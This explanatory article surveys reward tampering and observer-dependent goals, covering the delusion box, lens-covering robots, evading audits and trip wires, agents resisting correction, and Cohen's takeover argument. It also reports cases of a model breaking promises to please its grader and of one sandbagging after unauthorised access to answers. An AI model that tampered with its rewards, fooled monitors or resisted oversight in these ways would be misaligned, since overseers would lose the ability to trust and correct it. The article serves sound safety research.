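# Goals defined by what observers see, and the incentive to tamper with the observers

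## How a goal can depend on its observer

In artificial intelligence (AI), an observer-dependent goal is scored on what someone or something perceives of a result, not directly on the result. A cleaning robot that earns a point whenever a camera shows a tidy office has such a goal, as does a chatbot trained on users' ratings. The designers want a tidy office and useful answers, and the camera image and the ratings are usually a fair guide to both. They stop being reliable when the system can influence the camera or the users, because misleading an observer may be easier than doing the work.

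Research on the problem mostly uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning. A program, the agent, takes actions and receives a number, the reward, and training makes the actions that led to high reward more frequent. Sensors (a camera, a log file, a user's eyes) supply observations of the world, and the evaluator, which is a person, program or model, turns them into the score that the agent receives as its reward. The sensors and evaluator together make up the observer. The intended outcome is the state of the world that the designers want, whether or not anyone sees it. The observed reward is the score that the agent receives, and it may differ from what the intended outcome deserves.

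Textbook reinforcement learning leaves that difference out. It assumes that the reward reaching the agent always matches the true one, which *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato et al., 2020) calls the secure feedback assumption. The assumption is harmless in most simulators, because the agent can't alter the code that computes the reward. Outside a simulator, the agent and its observer share one physical world. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) notes that even a board game's score has to be computed by some sensor or set of transistors, and an agent with a wide enough range of actions could interfere with that hardware.

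### Scoring the world and scoring the view of it

Let s stand for the state of the world and U(s) for how good that state is by the designers' standard. An agent that maximises E[U(s)], the average of U(s) over everything that might happen, weighted by probability, can do better only by bringing about better states. Now let o be what the sensors deliver, with

o = O(s; θ).

The function O turns a state s into an observation o, and θ describes how the sensors work, such as where the camera points and whether the lens is clear. The evaluator gives the observation a score u(o), and the agent maximises E[u(o)]. This agent can still clean the room, which changes s. But it can also change θ so that a dirty room produces a clean picture, or change how the evaluator judges o so that a picture of a dirty room gets the highest score. This notation slightly simplifies that of *Reward Tampering Problems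 and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019), which analyses the problem.

*Environmental goals*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, describes a person who wants an apricot on a plate and presses a reward button when they see one there. The agent can supply an apricot. It can also make a fake that fools the person, take control of the button, change the link between the button and the signal the agent receives, or take control of that signal. All of these give the agent the same input, and an agent trained to obtain that input has no reason to prefer a real apricot.

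An agent cannot score s directly because it receives only observations and must infer the rest. In theory, according to Amodei and colleagues, some reward function over actions and observations is always equivalent to the true objective, but such functions often involve long chains of dependence that make them prohibitively hard to use. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proposed a more practical approach, in which the agent first infers a model of its environment from its actions and observations and then computes utility on that model. Similarly, a dog owner whose dogs are out of sight in the kitchen still has a view on whether they are happy, and has a motive to avoid any delusion that would distort that view. However, designers must describe what they value before the agent has learned its model, and the description may match nothing in the model. Hibbard supported the proposal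 with two worked examples but did not prove that it works for a broad class of agents.

### A cleaning robot with invented numbers

Suppose a robot is in a dirty room. It scores 1 if a camera shows a clean room and 0 otherwise, minus a penalty for the action it takes. It can clean the room, which succeeds with probability 0.8 and has a penalty of 0.2. Or it can cover the lens with a picture of a clean room, which is mistaken for the real room with probability 0.95 and has a penalty of 0.05. An uncovered camera always shows the room's true state. These numbers are made up for illustration.

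| Action | Expected score from the camera | Expected value if the room itself counted |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the room | 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.60 | 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.60 |
| Cover the lens | 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 | 0 − 0.05 = −0.05 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

Of the three options, covering the lens scores highest when judged by the camera's pictures and lowest when judged by the actual state of the room. Making the robot better at cleaning does not help much, since a robot that cleaned without fail would still net only 0.80. With the lens covered, the owner's records look encouraging, because the pictures show a clean room 95 per cent of the time instead of 80.

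An audit can remove the incentive to cover the lens. If an inspector checks the lens with probability q and subtracts 1 from the score when the robot has covered it, whether or not the picture passed, the expected score from covering is 0.90 − q. This is lower than the 0.60 from cleaning when q exceeds 0.3. A larger penalty lets the owner audit less often. With a penalty of 3, auditing more than one room in ten is enough.

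That threshold holds only if the robot can do nothing about the inspector, but an audit is an observation, and the robot may be able to tamper with it like any other. Suppose that for a further 0.05 the robot can take the picture down when it hears footsteps and put it back afterwards, and that this works half the time. Covering now nets 0.85 − 0.5q, and the owner has to audit more than half of all rooms. If the trick always works, no rate of auditing is high enough. Arbital makes the general point that a second channel that signals interference with the reward is useful until the agent can interfere with that channel too. Amodei and colleagues have the same reservation about trip wires, which are weaknesses that designers plant on purpose and monitor. A sufficiently capable agent might recognise the trip wire, leave it alone and do harm somewhere less obvious.

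### Tampering and gaming

The broadest term for what the robot does is specification gaming, which means scoring well without achieving the intended outcome. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a student who copies a classmate's homework and gets the marks without learning the material. It also describes a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The arm's reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the red block over. The height was measured correctly, but the designers had specified the wrong thing to measure.

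Tampering is narrower. It means changing how observations or judgments depend on the world, beyond the range that the designers intended. A child who holds a thermometer against a lamp to stay home from school is tampering, because the reading no longer follows the child's temperature. The definition allows for an intended range because some changes are ordinary. As Everitt and colleagues observe, a robot that turns its head changes what its camera shows of the room, and this is acceptable. They also address the objection that a camera with a picture taped over it still shows whatever is in front of it, so in one sense the sensor works exactly as before. They answer by defining tampering in terms of the features that matter to the task. Taping the picture over the camera counts as tampering because it breaks the link between the mess on the floor and the image.

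In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) use the term "measurement tampering" for cases in which several measurements falsely agree that the intended outcome occurred. A child fakes a fever this way by warming the thermometer and pressing a hot-water bottle to their forehead before a parent feels it. Similarly, a coding model might force all of its unit tests (small programs that check whether code works) to pass without finishing the task. Roger and colleagues call such a case a fake positive, and use "real positive" for a case in which the measurements are favourable and the outcome did occur.

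Reward tampering is interference with any part of the process that produces the reward, including its inputs. For example, an employee might edit the spreadsheet that calculates the annual bonus. Covering a lens with a picture is also tampering, because the picture corrupts an input. The process can also include a person. Kumar and colleagues imagine a personal assistant program that is rated by its user and gets the user addicted to games, because an addicted user's preferences are easier to predict and satisfy. The user's ratings are sincere, but the program has changed the user's preferences. Kumar and colleagues concede that tampering is hard to define exactly, even when intuitions about a case are clear. It is hard to define in this case because useful advice also changes people's preferences.

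Researchers use these terms differently. Amodei and colleagues put nearly all of this under "reward hacking", whereas *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses that term only for exploits that a model learns during training, and studies specification gaming after deployment. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) defines reward hacking as exploiting the reward signal or the evaluation mechanism. Everitt and colleagues don't count merely gaming a reward function as reward tampering, but they do count tampering with the function's inputs as a kind of gaming. Under the definitions given here, tampering is always a form of specification gaming, while the flipped Lego block is an example of gaming without tampering.

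### People and models as evaluators

For a language model, the observation is usually the text of an answer, and the difficult part of the observer is the evaluator. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a learned model of preferences replaces a hand-written reward function. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) divides the method into two parts. First, people compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Developers fit a reward model r to these choices, commonly with the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the probability that answer A beats answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). If A scores one point higher than B, the formula predicts that people will prefer A about 73 per cent of the time. Second, the developers train the language model to produce answers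 with a high r. Whether an answer is true affects its reward only to the extent that it influences the people comparing answers, and the reward model may also misjudge what those people would have preferred.

When a program can check an answer, such as a sum, developers can reward correctness directly. For other tasks, they increasingly use an AI judge, a language model that marks each answer, often against a list of criteria. In one experiment, *Autorubric* (2026) used a Google Gemini model as the judge on 402 prompts, with about seven yes-or-no criteria each. The judging cost roughly $12 for fifty training steps, and the average score on held-out prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model on medical and scientific questions with five different judges, and the results varied substantially depending on the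 judge.

### Incentive, intention and behaviour

The cleaning robot's calculations show that it has an incentive to cover the lens, because doing so raises its score. Everitt and colleagues say an agent has an incentive to cause an event if it is able to cause it and the event increases the agent's observed reward. We can check both conditions on paper before anyone builds the robot, but we can't infer from them what a particular robot will do, or why.

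Alex Turner argued in the essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward strengthens whatever computations led up to it. A robot that earns reward for picking up trash may therefore learn routines for recognising trash and putting it away, and never come to value the reward signal itself. If so, "maximises E[u(o)]" describes the pressure that training exerts but may describe the trained agent poorly. The incentive to tamper remains, however, because training will also strengthen lens-covering if the robot ever happens to try it.

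*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives a usable test for intention. An agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would be just as good for the agent once that other action was guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. Alice waters her plants to make them grow, and she would not bother if they were certain to grow anyway. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intends to get the money, since he would leave the garage standing if the money came regardless. He does not intend to destroy the car, because he would still light the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway.

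Two robots clean a room with a camera they cannot reach. One maximises E[u(o)], the expected utility of what the camera observes, and the other maximises E[U(s)], the expected utility of the room's actual state. Their behaviour looks identical. If the camera were guaranteed to show a clean room whatever happened, the first robot would stop cleaning and the second would carry on.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, ran a similar test on language models. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents with opposite accounts of what its grader rewards. In one account, the grader valued finishing the task and the leadership of OpenAI, the model's developer, valued honesty. The other account swapped the two. They then gave both copies a coding task that could be finished only by breaking an explicit promise. At a late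 stage of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model, without safety training, the copy taught that the grader valued finishing the task broke the promise 87 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the copy taught that the grader valued honesty. At an earlier stage, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. These results are good evidence that beliefs about the grader drove the late model's choices and came to matter more as training went on. They don't show whether the grader's approval was the model's final aim or a means to something else.

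When models are observed gaming a goal, it matters who created the opportunity. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of experiments, treats it as established that models can game specifications and tamper with rewards, but as uncertain whether they would do so under natural conditions. Some cases did arise without a prompt to provoke them. Højmark and colleagues cite one from the AI company Anthropic's documentation for its Claude Mythos model. A model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because it reasoned that a perfect score would look suspicious to anyone who checked.

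## The delusion box and agents that rewrite their inputs

The cleaning robot had to find a picture and tape it over its camera lens to falsify its input. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau removed that difficulty by imagining a delusion box, a device that lets an agent replace its sensor data with any data it chooses. They then worked out which kinds of agent would use it.

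Their agents are modeled on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a learning agent. AIXI starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis, gives simpler ones more weight, drops those that conflict with its experience, and takes the action with the highest expected utility across the remaining hypotheses. No computer could run AIXI, but it is useful as a theoretical limit because if an ideal agent fakes its inputs, lack of intelligence is not the reason.

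Before Ring and Orseau's 2011 paper, Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued that AIXI would find ways to control its own reward channel, and so would not do what its users meant to teach it through that channel. Daniel Dewey argued, also in 2011, that agents trained on reward would alter their environments to collect it, whether or not they achieved what their designers intended. Ring and Orseau added a single setting for comparing reward seekers with agents that have other aims.

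### Four agents and one box

The setting divides the world into an inner environment and the box. The inner environment produces an observation oᵉ, the box applies a function d to it, and the agent receives

o = d(oᵉ).

Each action has two parts, an instruction to the inner environment and a program, d, for the box. At the start, d passes everything through unchanged. Taping a picture over a lens amounts to choosing a d that returns the same output for every input. The agent doesn't know in advance that it has a box, but Ring and Orseau assume it has explored enough to consider one as likely as their argument requires.

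The reward seeker receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation and maximises its total reward over a fixed number of future steps. It programs the delusion box to replace each reward with 1. It can leave the rest of the observation unchanged, so it still sees the world accurately.

The goal seeker scores once, when its observations match a description of the goal, and each step of delay halves the score's value. It can use the box to produce the shortest run of observations that fits the description. Suppose that run takes 2 steps and honest work takes 10. If the agent believes with probability P that it has a box, faking is worth at least P × 2⁻² and honest work at most 2⁻¹⁰. Faking is therefore worth more whenever P exceeds 1/256, and this threshold would be lower if honest work took longer.

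The prediction seeker earns a point whenever it correctly guesses its next observation. It often guesses wrong in a complicated world, so it programs the box to output a sequence it can predict perfectly, which also cuts it off from the world.

The knowledge seeker tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as possible by some future date. It can learn from output it wrote itself that a box exists, but not what lies behind it. Ring and Orseau therefore argue that an optimal knowledge seeker, one that already knows the true environment, may try the box but will not use it consistently. They expect a knowledge seeker that has to learn its environment to behave similarly.

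They call these results "statements" supported by "arguments", and avoid the words "theorem" and "proof" for the set as a whole. They also suggest that a knowledge seeker may be the best design for a general artificial intelligence. That is hard to accept for most purposes, because a knowledge seeker would keep the camera clear but have no reason to clean the office unless cleaning taught it something. Hibbard also objects that its utility function is too specialised, and looks for a remedy that suits agents with many different jobs.

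### When the reward seeker switches

The reward seeker's decision depends on P(DB), the probability it assigns to having a delusion box, and r̄, the average reward it expects if it has a box and doesn't use it.

An agent that tries the delusion box receives 1 if the box exists and at least 0 if it doesn't, so the expected value of trying is at least P(DB), the probability that the box exists.

Suppose it works honestly instead. If the box exists, it receives r̄. If not, Ring and Orseau generously allow it the maximum reward of 1. Honest work is then worth at most

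P(DB) × r̄ + (1 − P(DB)) × 1 = 1 − P(DB) × (1 − r̄).

The box is certain to be the better choice when P(DB) > 1 − P(DB) × (1 − r̄). Collecting the terms in P(DB) gives P(DB) × (2 − r̄) > 1, or

P(DB) > 1/(2 − r̄).

This is the latest point at which the agent switches. It may switch much earlier, because honest work rarely earns a perfect score. If honest work earns r̄ whether or not a box exists, P(DB) > r̄ is enough for the agent to switch. The last column of the table uses this less generous assumption, which is not Ring and Orseau's.

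| Expected reward without the box (r̄) | Agent uses the box no later than | Enough if honest work always earns r̄ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | P(DB) = 0.50 | any P(DB) above 0 |
| 0.5 | P(DB) ≈ 0.67 | P(DB) above 0.50 |
| 0.9 | P(DB) ≈ 0.91 | P(DB) above 0.90 |

The harder the task, the less evidence the agent needs before it abandons the task for the box. An agent that earns almost nothing switches by the time P(DB) reaches about 0.5, while one that already earns 0.9 may wait until P(DB) reaches 0.91. This is a problem for designers, because they gain most from help with hard tasks. Better training raises r̄ and so postpones the switch, but the threshold reaches 1 only if the agent earns the maximum reward from honest work, and exploration can bring P(DB) as close to 1 as the agent likes.

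### An agent that only needs to survive

The calculation includes no penalty for using the box, because nothing can happen to the agent. Ring and Orseau then placed the agent's program inside the inner environment, which could now read and overwrite it. An agent whose program is overwritten may no longer pursue its original utility, and in this sense it can die. For comparison, they defined a survival agent, which scores 1 at each step if its program is still the original and 0 otherwise.

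"Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents" argues that an optimal reward seeker with a delusion box behaves exactly like the survival agent. The reward seeker sets the box to deliver a reward of 1 as long as its program is intact. If something replaces the program, the replacement makes the box deliver 0. The survival agent's utility is also 1 while its program is intact and 0 otherwise, so the two agents have the same utility at every step. They also look equally far ahead, so they choose the same actions, and the task that the reward was supposed to encourage no longer affects the reward seeker's behavior.

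The equivalence requires special conditions. The only possible replacement program is a "simpleton" that repeats the same action forever and makes the box output 0. The agent must also keep receiving information about the world, including its true reward, alongside the faked number. And it must already know how its environment works, although Ring and Orseau think a learning agent should end up behaving the same way. Their claim that the result has a more general meaning for real reward seekers "under reasonable circumstances" is a conjecture. The argument depends heavily on the simpleton making the box output 0. If an intruder could install a program that also set the box to 1, the reward seeker could get full reward without its original program and would have no reason to resist.

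Unlike the reward seeker, goal seekers and prediction seekers face a conflict. They have to overwrite what they see to benefit from the box, but they need to see threats to survive. Ring and Orseau suggest that a goal seeker might first reach a safe state, perhaps by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and then turn on the box. Even the survival agent can form a distorted picture of the world. In one environment they describe, one action deletes the agent's program for a single step. Once the agent considers this sufficiently likely, it never tries the action again, so it would never find out if the action later became harmless.

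The knowledge seeker also protects its program, because it can't learn without it. But keeping the program intact doesn't guarantee learning, so the agent has to do more than survive.

### Computing utility from a model

Hibbard's reply keeps the delusion box but changes what the agent computes utility from. The reward, goal and prediction seekers all compute utility from their observations, so a faked observation can be worth as much as a real one. Hibbard's agent instead computes utility from the state of the world, as estimated by its learned model.

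The easier of Hibbard's two examples works like a bet on a lamp. The lamp stays on or off for four steps, then is randomly set to on or off again. At every step the agent bets on the lamp's next state and scores 1 if it is right. Its only sensor shows the lamp, but the agent can turn on an override, called the delusion box, that makes the sensor show whatever the agent chooses.

With the override off, the agent sees each new state and correctly predicts the next three steps, but it has to guess the fourth, when the lamp resets. Its average score is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. If it keeps the override on, it can't see the lamp and is right half the time. An agent that scored its bets against the sensor's reading would keep the override on, because it could make the reading match any bet and score 1 every time.

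| What the bet has to match | Override off | Override always on |
|---|---|---|
| The sensor's reading | 0.875 | 1 |
| The lamp, according to the agent's model | 0.875 | 0.5 |

The agent first has to learn that the lamp and the reading are different things, which it does during a training period with a separate utility function. When it turns the override on for a step or two and then off, the reading returns to its previous value, so something other than the sensor must have stored that value.

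The example gives the agent a reason not to blind itself permanently, but no reason to watch all the time, since looking at the lamp just after each reset is enough for a score of 0.875. Hibbard acknowledges a related limit in deterministic environments, where an agent with an accurate model no longer needs observations to predict what will happen and places no extra value on them.

The designers' advance description of what they value must also refer to the lamp rather than the sensor's reading, or the agent will again have an observer-dependent goal. Hibbard thinks designers can do this in the physical world, for example by describing a particular person and that person's health, but he doesn't specify the matching method.

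The model must also be accurate. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, a short restatement of the proposal, answers that an agent with a bad model will have simpler and more serious problems than self-delusion. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while trying to dry their hair. This is true, but it doesn't address the case where a model is accurate about most things and wrong about whether the office is clean.

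Hibbard proves that an agent won't rewrite its utility function so that faking its inputs would raise its utility, because it judges every proposed rewrite by its current utility function. The proof assumes that the agent changes itself only for a strict improvement and that the environment can neither read nor write the agent's program. It therefore doesn't cover Ring and Orseau's survival setting, where the environment can do both.

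Dewey proposed a different remedy, in which the agent considers a pool of possible utility functions and weights them according to what it observes. Everitt and colleagues later analysed rewards based on an agent's beliefs, an idea close to Hibbard's.

### Whether training produces a reward seeker

The agents in these thought experiments maximise utility by definition, whereas present-day systems acquire their behaviour through training. Turner's objection that reward reinforces whatever computations preceded it applies here. He accepts that AIXI would take over its reward channel, but denies that AIXI is a good model of what trained systems become as they improve.

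Suppose a robot earns reward for putting away trash in a blue room. Reward accompanies blue walls as well as tidying, but few people would expect the robot to end up valuing blue walls. Turner argues that selection for reward is just as much selection for whatever accompanies reward, so it doesn't favour agents that value reward itself. Evolution selected people for reproductive success, but most people don't pursue it directly. If a robot that already cares about tidying understood that pressing its own reward button would train it to care about the button, it would also have a reason not to press it.

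Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne reached a very different conclusion about highly advanced agents in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022). Cohen explained the argument in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. In his example, a magic box displays a number showing how good the world is, and a camera reads the number and passes it to an agent as its reward. Two models fit all the rewards the agent has received so far. In what Cohen calls the distal model, reward equals the number on the box, while in the proximal model, it equals the number the camera sees. If the agent puts a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera, the reward matches the number on the paper, and the agent learns that the proximal model is correct.

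The argument depends on six assumptions:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
3. It does not start out considering the distal model far more plausible than the proximal one.
4. Experiments to tell the models apart are cheap.
5. Its available actions are rich enough to make taking over the world possible.
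6. A sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a less capable opponent, here humanity, in any contest that it can win.

The first four lead the agent to tamper, and the last two make the outcome catastrophic. In an article for The Decoder, the researchers wrote that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably be incompatible with human survival. Cohen's reasoning resembles Ring and Orseau's survival result. An agent that only set its reward to the maximum would expect people to notice and switch it off, so it would also have to stop them from interfering.

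The first four assumptions also fill a gap in the delusion-box argument. Ring and Orseau assumed that the agent would come to think a box likely enough, and Cohen describes how it might find out. Whether it runs a test depends on how far ahead it looks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent gives the proximal model a 1 per cent chance, that testing it means losing 1 unit of reward, and that tampering would gain 0.4 units per step. The expected gain exceeds the loss if the agent cares about more than 250 future steps, because 0.01 × 0.4 × 250 = 1. An agent that cares only about its next five rewards would not run the test. Cohen therefore recommends short horizons and physical isolation as safeguards. An operator would be shut in with the agent, and the agent would care only about reward received before the operator left.

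One of the interviewers suggested another remedy, holding paper in front of the camera during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that the proximal model could still fit this correction. If a button marks the false rewards, the agent can conclude that reward is the number the camera records whenever nobody is pressing the button. Enough complications of this kind might make the proximal model implausible, and Cohen would like people to investigate that.

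Turner and Cohen differ most clearly over the first three assumptions. Turner argues that a trained agent may have useful routines for tidying without any hypothesis about the source of its reward. Cohen answers that routines aren't enough for an agent that must keep learning what to do. A program playing a series of unfamiliar video games has to treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence of what it should achieve, and it may be able to interfere with that observation. This reply is strongest for agents that continue to receive feedback after training. Many deployed systems don't, and Cohen responds that such systems will be of limited use in some settings.

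The second assumption requires that the agent want to know which model of reward is correct. Turner's tidying robot doesn't, since the answer would not help it put away trash. The disagreement over the third assumption is partly about wording. Cohen concedes that a chess program would probably never consider the proximal model, because "reward comes from winning" is much simpler than a theory involving a computer on planet Earth. He regards saying that the program believes reward comes from winning as the same claim as saying that it just wants to win. Both describe an agent with a very strong initial bias towards the intended task. It is still unclear how often training on broad, real-world tasks produces such an agent.

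Cohen and Turner also disagree about what better training will do. Cohen attributes the gap between human goals and reproductive success to evolution's slowness and its reliance on real experience. A training algorithm can also test an agent on imagined situations and discard behaviour that fails to earn reward in them. But Turner's point about selection still applies to any situation, real or imagined, in which finishing the task and earning the reward coincide.

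Success in training can't show which of these motives an AI has, because all of them can produce it. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* points out that the rival predictions share the justification that an AI with any of the proposed motives would behave in ways that reinforcement learning favours. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as a natural hypothesis because it is a simple goal that avoids unnecessary intermediate reasoning, but argues that the same features make several related goals plausible too.

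Turner has since withdrawn a 2022 argument that an agent would know nothing about reward early in training, when its goals were forming. Language models have read about reward before anyone trains them on it. Turner now considers it more likely that agents will pursue reward directly, but still predicts that ordinary training won't produce an agent that reliably chooses reward over finishing the task when it can't have both.

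Under OpenAI's broader definition, a model is reward-seeking if it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards, either for approval itself or as a means to something else. The late-stage o3 model that Højmark and colleagues tested fits this definition, because its willingness to break a promise depended heavily on what it believed its grader valued. That supports Cohen's first assumption for at least one language model. However, neither copy of the model could set its own reward, so the experiment does not show whether it would have used a delusion box.

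## Fake diamonds on a camera lens

A delusion box lets an agent fully control its inputs without effort. Everitt and colleagues analyse an agent that has to make some effort to delude itself. The agent moves one step at a time in a gridworld, a small simulated board of square tiles. The board holds a diamond, a rock and a goal area, and the agent pushes an object by walking into it. The designers want diamonds in the goal area.

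The agent sees only four tiles, above and to the right of it. The reward function, the program that computes the reward, takes the same four tiles as input and gives reward for each diamond visible in the goal area. The agent can tamper with its view by visiting either of two tiles. Each visit to one adds a fake diamond, and each visit to the other adds a fake rock. The fakes stay in view as the agent moves, like pictures taped over parts of a camera lens. If the agent tries to add a fifth fake, all of them disappear.

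If the game is long enough, the agent gets the most reward by collecting four fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area, because the reward function can then count four diamonds on a board that has only one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that delivering the real diamond takes 3 steps and then earns 1 per step, while collecting the fakes and reaching the goal area takes 12 steps and then earns 4 per step. Over T steps, delivering the real diamond earns T − 3 and tampering earns 4(T − 12), so tampering earns more in any game longer than 15 steps. In a game of 100 steps, tampering earns 352 and delivering the real diamond earns 97.

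### Drawing the incentive

Everitt and colleagues analyse the game with a causal influence diagram, which maps what can affect what in a decision. Square nodes stand for the agent's decisions, diamond-shaped nodes for the quantities it tries to maximise, and round nodes for everything else. A solid arrow from X to Y means that X can influence Y. A dotted arrow from X to a decision means that the agent knows X when it decides. The arrows never form a loop. A separate set of probabilities describes how much each node actually depends on the nodes that point to it.

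Everitt, Fox and colleagues introduce these diagrams in *Incentives from a causal perspective* with the example of Mr Jones, who reads the weather forecast and decides whether to turn on his sprinkler. Arrows run from the sprinkler and the weather to the grass. Mr Jones wants green grass, so he would control the weather if he could. But no arrow runs from his sprinkler to the weather, so controlling the weather can't be an instrumental goal for him, meaning something he does to get what he wants.

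The general test is whether a directed path, a route that follows the arrows, runs from the agent's decision through X to its reward. *Agent Incentives* (2021) proves that this test is sound and complete. Without such a path, the agent has no incentive to control X, whatever the probabilities are, and any such path creates the incentive under at least one set of probabilities.

In the gridworld, let A₁ be the agent's first action, S₂ the positions of the objects afterwards, θ₂ the fakes on the lens, O₂ the view and R₂ the reward. Two paths lead from the action to the reward:

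- A₁ → S₂ → O₂ → R₂, where the agent moves a real diamond.
- A₁ → θ₂ → O₂ → R₂, where the agent changes what the lens shows.

The designers had only the path through S₂ in mind. The path through θ₂ makes tampering a possible means to reward.

To test whether the agent has an incentive to control the lens, we can imagine splitting its action into two copies, one that affects only the lens and one that affects everything else. If the real diamond stays in the goal area and the lens copy adds four fakes, the reward rises from 1 to 4, so the agent does have this incentive.

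That conclusion depended on the rules of the game as well as the arrows. If the fakes were so crude that the reward function ignored them, the diagram could look the same, but the agent would gain nothing by collecting them. Everitt and colleagues therefore use a diagram only to show that an incentive is absent. If the agent had no way to affect the lens, the arrow from A₁ to θ₂ would be missing, and the agent would have no reason to tamper, whatever the probabilities were.

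A proof that an incentive is absent depends on the diagram being correct, since each missing arrow is an assumption about the world. The basic test also covers only a single agent making a single decision, and it can mislead when several parts of a system adapt to each other. In some training methods, for example, a network called the actor chooses actions and another called the critic scores them. The actor's payoff is the critic's score, so the diagram has no path from the actor's choice through the resulting state to its payoff. But the critic learns to predict real reward, so the actor behaves as if it had an incentive to control the state.

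*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) trained agents on a small grid task with an additional reward that came from the agents' own internal signals. All 20 runs solved the task. When agents also had a "reset" action that let them tamper with this reward, only 4 of 20 did. The action disrupted learning even though the agents did not end up using it constantly. Late in training, they used it on 7.9 per cent of steps, less often than the 14.3 per cent expected from random choices.

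### Changing the lens or changing the reward function

Taping fake diamonds to the lens is input tampering, because the reward function still works as written but receives false information. Everitt and colleagues use a different board to show reward-function tampering, in which the agent alters the function itself. On this board, one tile sets the reward for each diamond and another sets the reward for each rock. Each reward is either +1 or −1, and stepping on its tile flips it. The rewards start out wrong, favouring rocks and penalising diamonds, and a user on the board corrects them if the agent walks past. A standard reward-maximising agent sets both to +1 and collects all the diamonds and rocks.

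Gaming a badly written reward function, as the robot arm did with the Lego block, requires no tampering.

| Problem | What the agent changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input tampering | How the view depends on the world | A self-driving car finds a GPS bug that makes it appear to have arrived, and stops driving |
| Reward-function tampering | The function, or the feedback that trains it | An agent writes its own software update, which always gives the maximum reward |
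| Gaming without tampering | Only the world | An agent delivers rocks because the function pays for rocks by mistake |

The remedy depends on the kind of tampering. A reward function is a program, so an agent can run it on an imagined future. In 2007, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that agents judge every future they consider by their current reward function, so that, like Hibbard's agent, they gain nothing directly by changing it.

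The agent may still have an incentive to protect its current function. If it takes into account that a corrected function would change its later actions, it avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks. Everitt and colleagues show that this incentive disappears if the agent plans as though its current function will guide all its future actions. It then has no reason to seek or avoid the correction, and on this board it walks past the user and starts gathering diamonds.

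This works only if the reward function is defined over states of the world and is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If people could inspect the function, for example, the agent might change the function to convince them that it will cooperate.

Another design treats the user's corrections as evidence about what the user wants. Such an agent goes to the user as soon as possible. However, the designers must specify how corrections relate to the user's wishes, because the agent never observes those wishes directly and can't learn the relationship from data. The agent might also have such a strong incentive to get information that it forcefully interrogates the user.

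None of these designs removes the incentive to put fake diamonds on the camera lens. An agent that applies its current reward function to the views it expects still prefers a view of four fake diamonds.

### When the agent needs a clear view

The agent has one reason to leave the lens alone, because its own observations come through the same lens as the reward function's input. With fakes over all four tiles, the agent can't see where the objects are and may choose worse actions. In the diagram, this is another path from the view to later reward, through the agent's next decision.

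This reason matters little for an agent that can already predict the board without looking. Hibbard's agent has the same limit. The reason also matters little for an agent that can fake only the reward, as Ring and Orseau's reward seeker did.

An agent loses no useful information by tampering with observations that it is scored on but doesn't use to act. For example, if a cleaning robot steers with its own sensors and is scored through a ceiling camera, it can cover the camera and still steer. Its incentive to tamper is therefore stronger than if it steered by the camera. A designer could instead score the robot through the sensors it steers with, but would then give up an independent view of the room.

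### Rewarding the whole history

A reward function whose only input is the latest view may not distinguish a fake diamond from a real one. A history-based reward function takes as input everything the agent has seen and done, so it can also depend on how the agent arrived at that view.

Everitt and colleagues show that some history-based reward function avoids input tampering whenever a deterministic policy reliably does the task. A deterministic policy is a rule that fixes one action for every possible history. The reward function can compare the agent's actions with this rule and stop giving reward at the first difference. In the gridworld, it would give reward only if the agent takes one step up, then moves right, then stops. The policy has to be deterministic because one can't tell from a single history whether an agent was following a random rule. In an unpredictable or unfamiliar environment,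 a reliable policy usually also needs observations that are informative about the task.

The result is hard to use because designers who can write down the right policy could install it directly instead of training an agent. They want a function that recognises a finished task however the agent did it, and such a function again has to determine what is behind the tape. History-based rewards also can't stop reward-function tampering by themselves, because the original function can't lower the agent's reward after the agent has replaced it.

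### Rewarding what the agent believes

The other remedy builds on Hibbard's proposal to compute utility from the agent's model of the world. An agent can plan with a predictive model, which forecasts what it will see after each possible action. The model summarises past observations and actions in a belief state, such as a 95 per cent probability that the goal area is empty. A belief-based reward function scores this belief state instead of the camera's view. If an agent has taped four fake diamonds to its lens but still believes that the goal area is empty, it gets no reward for them.

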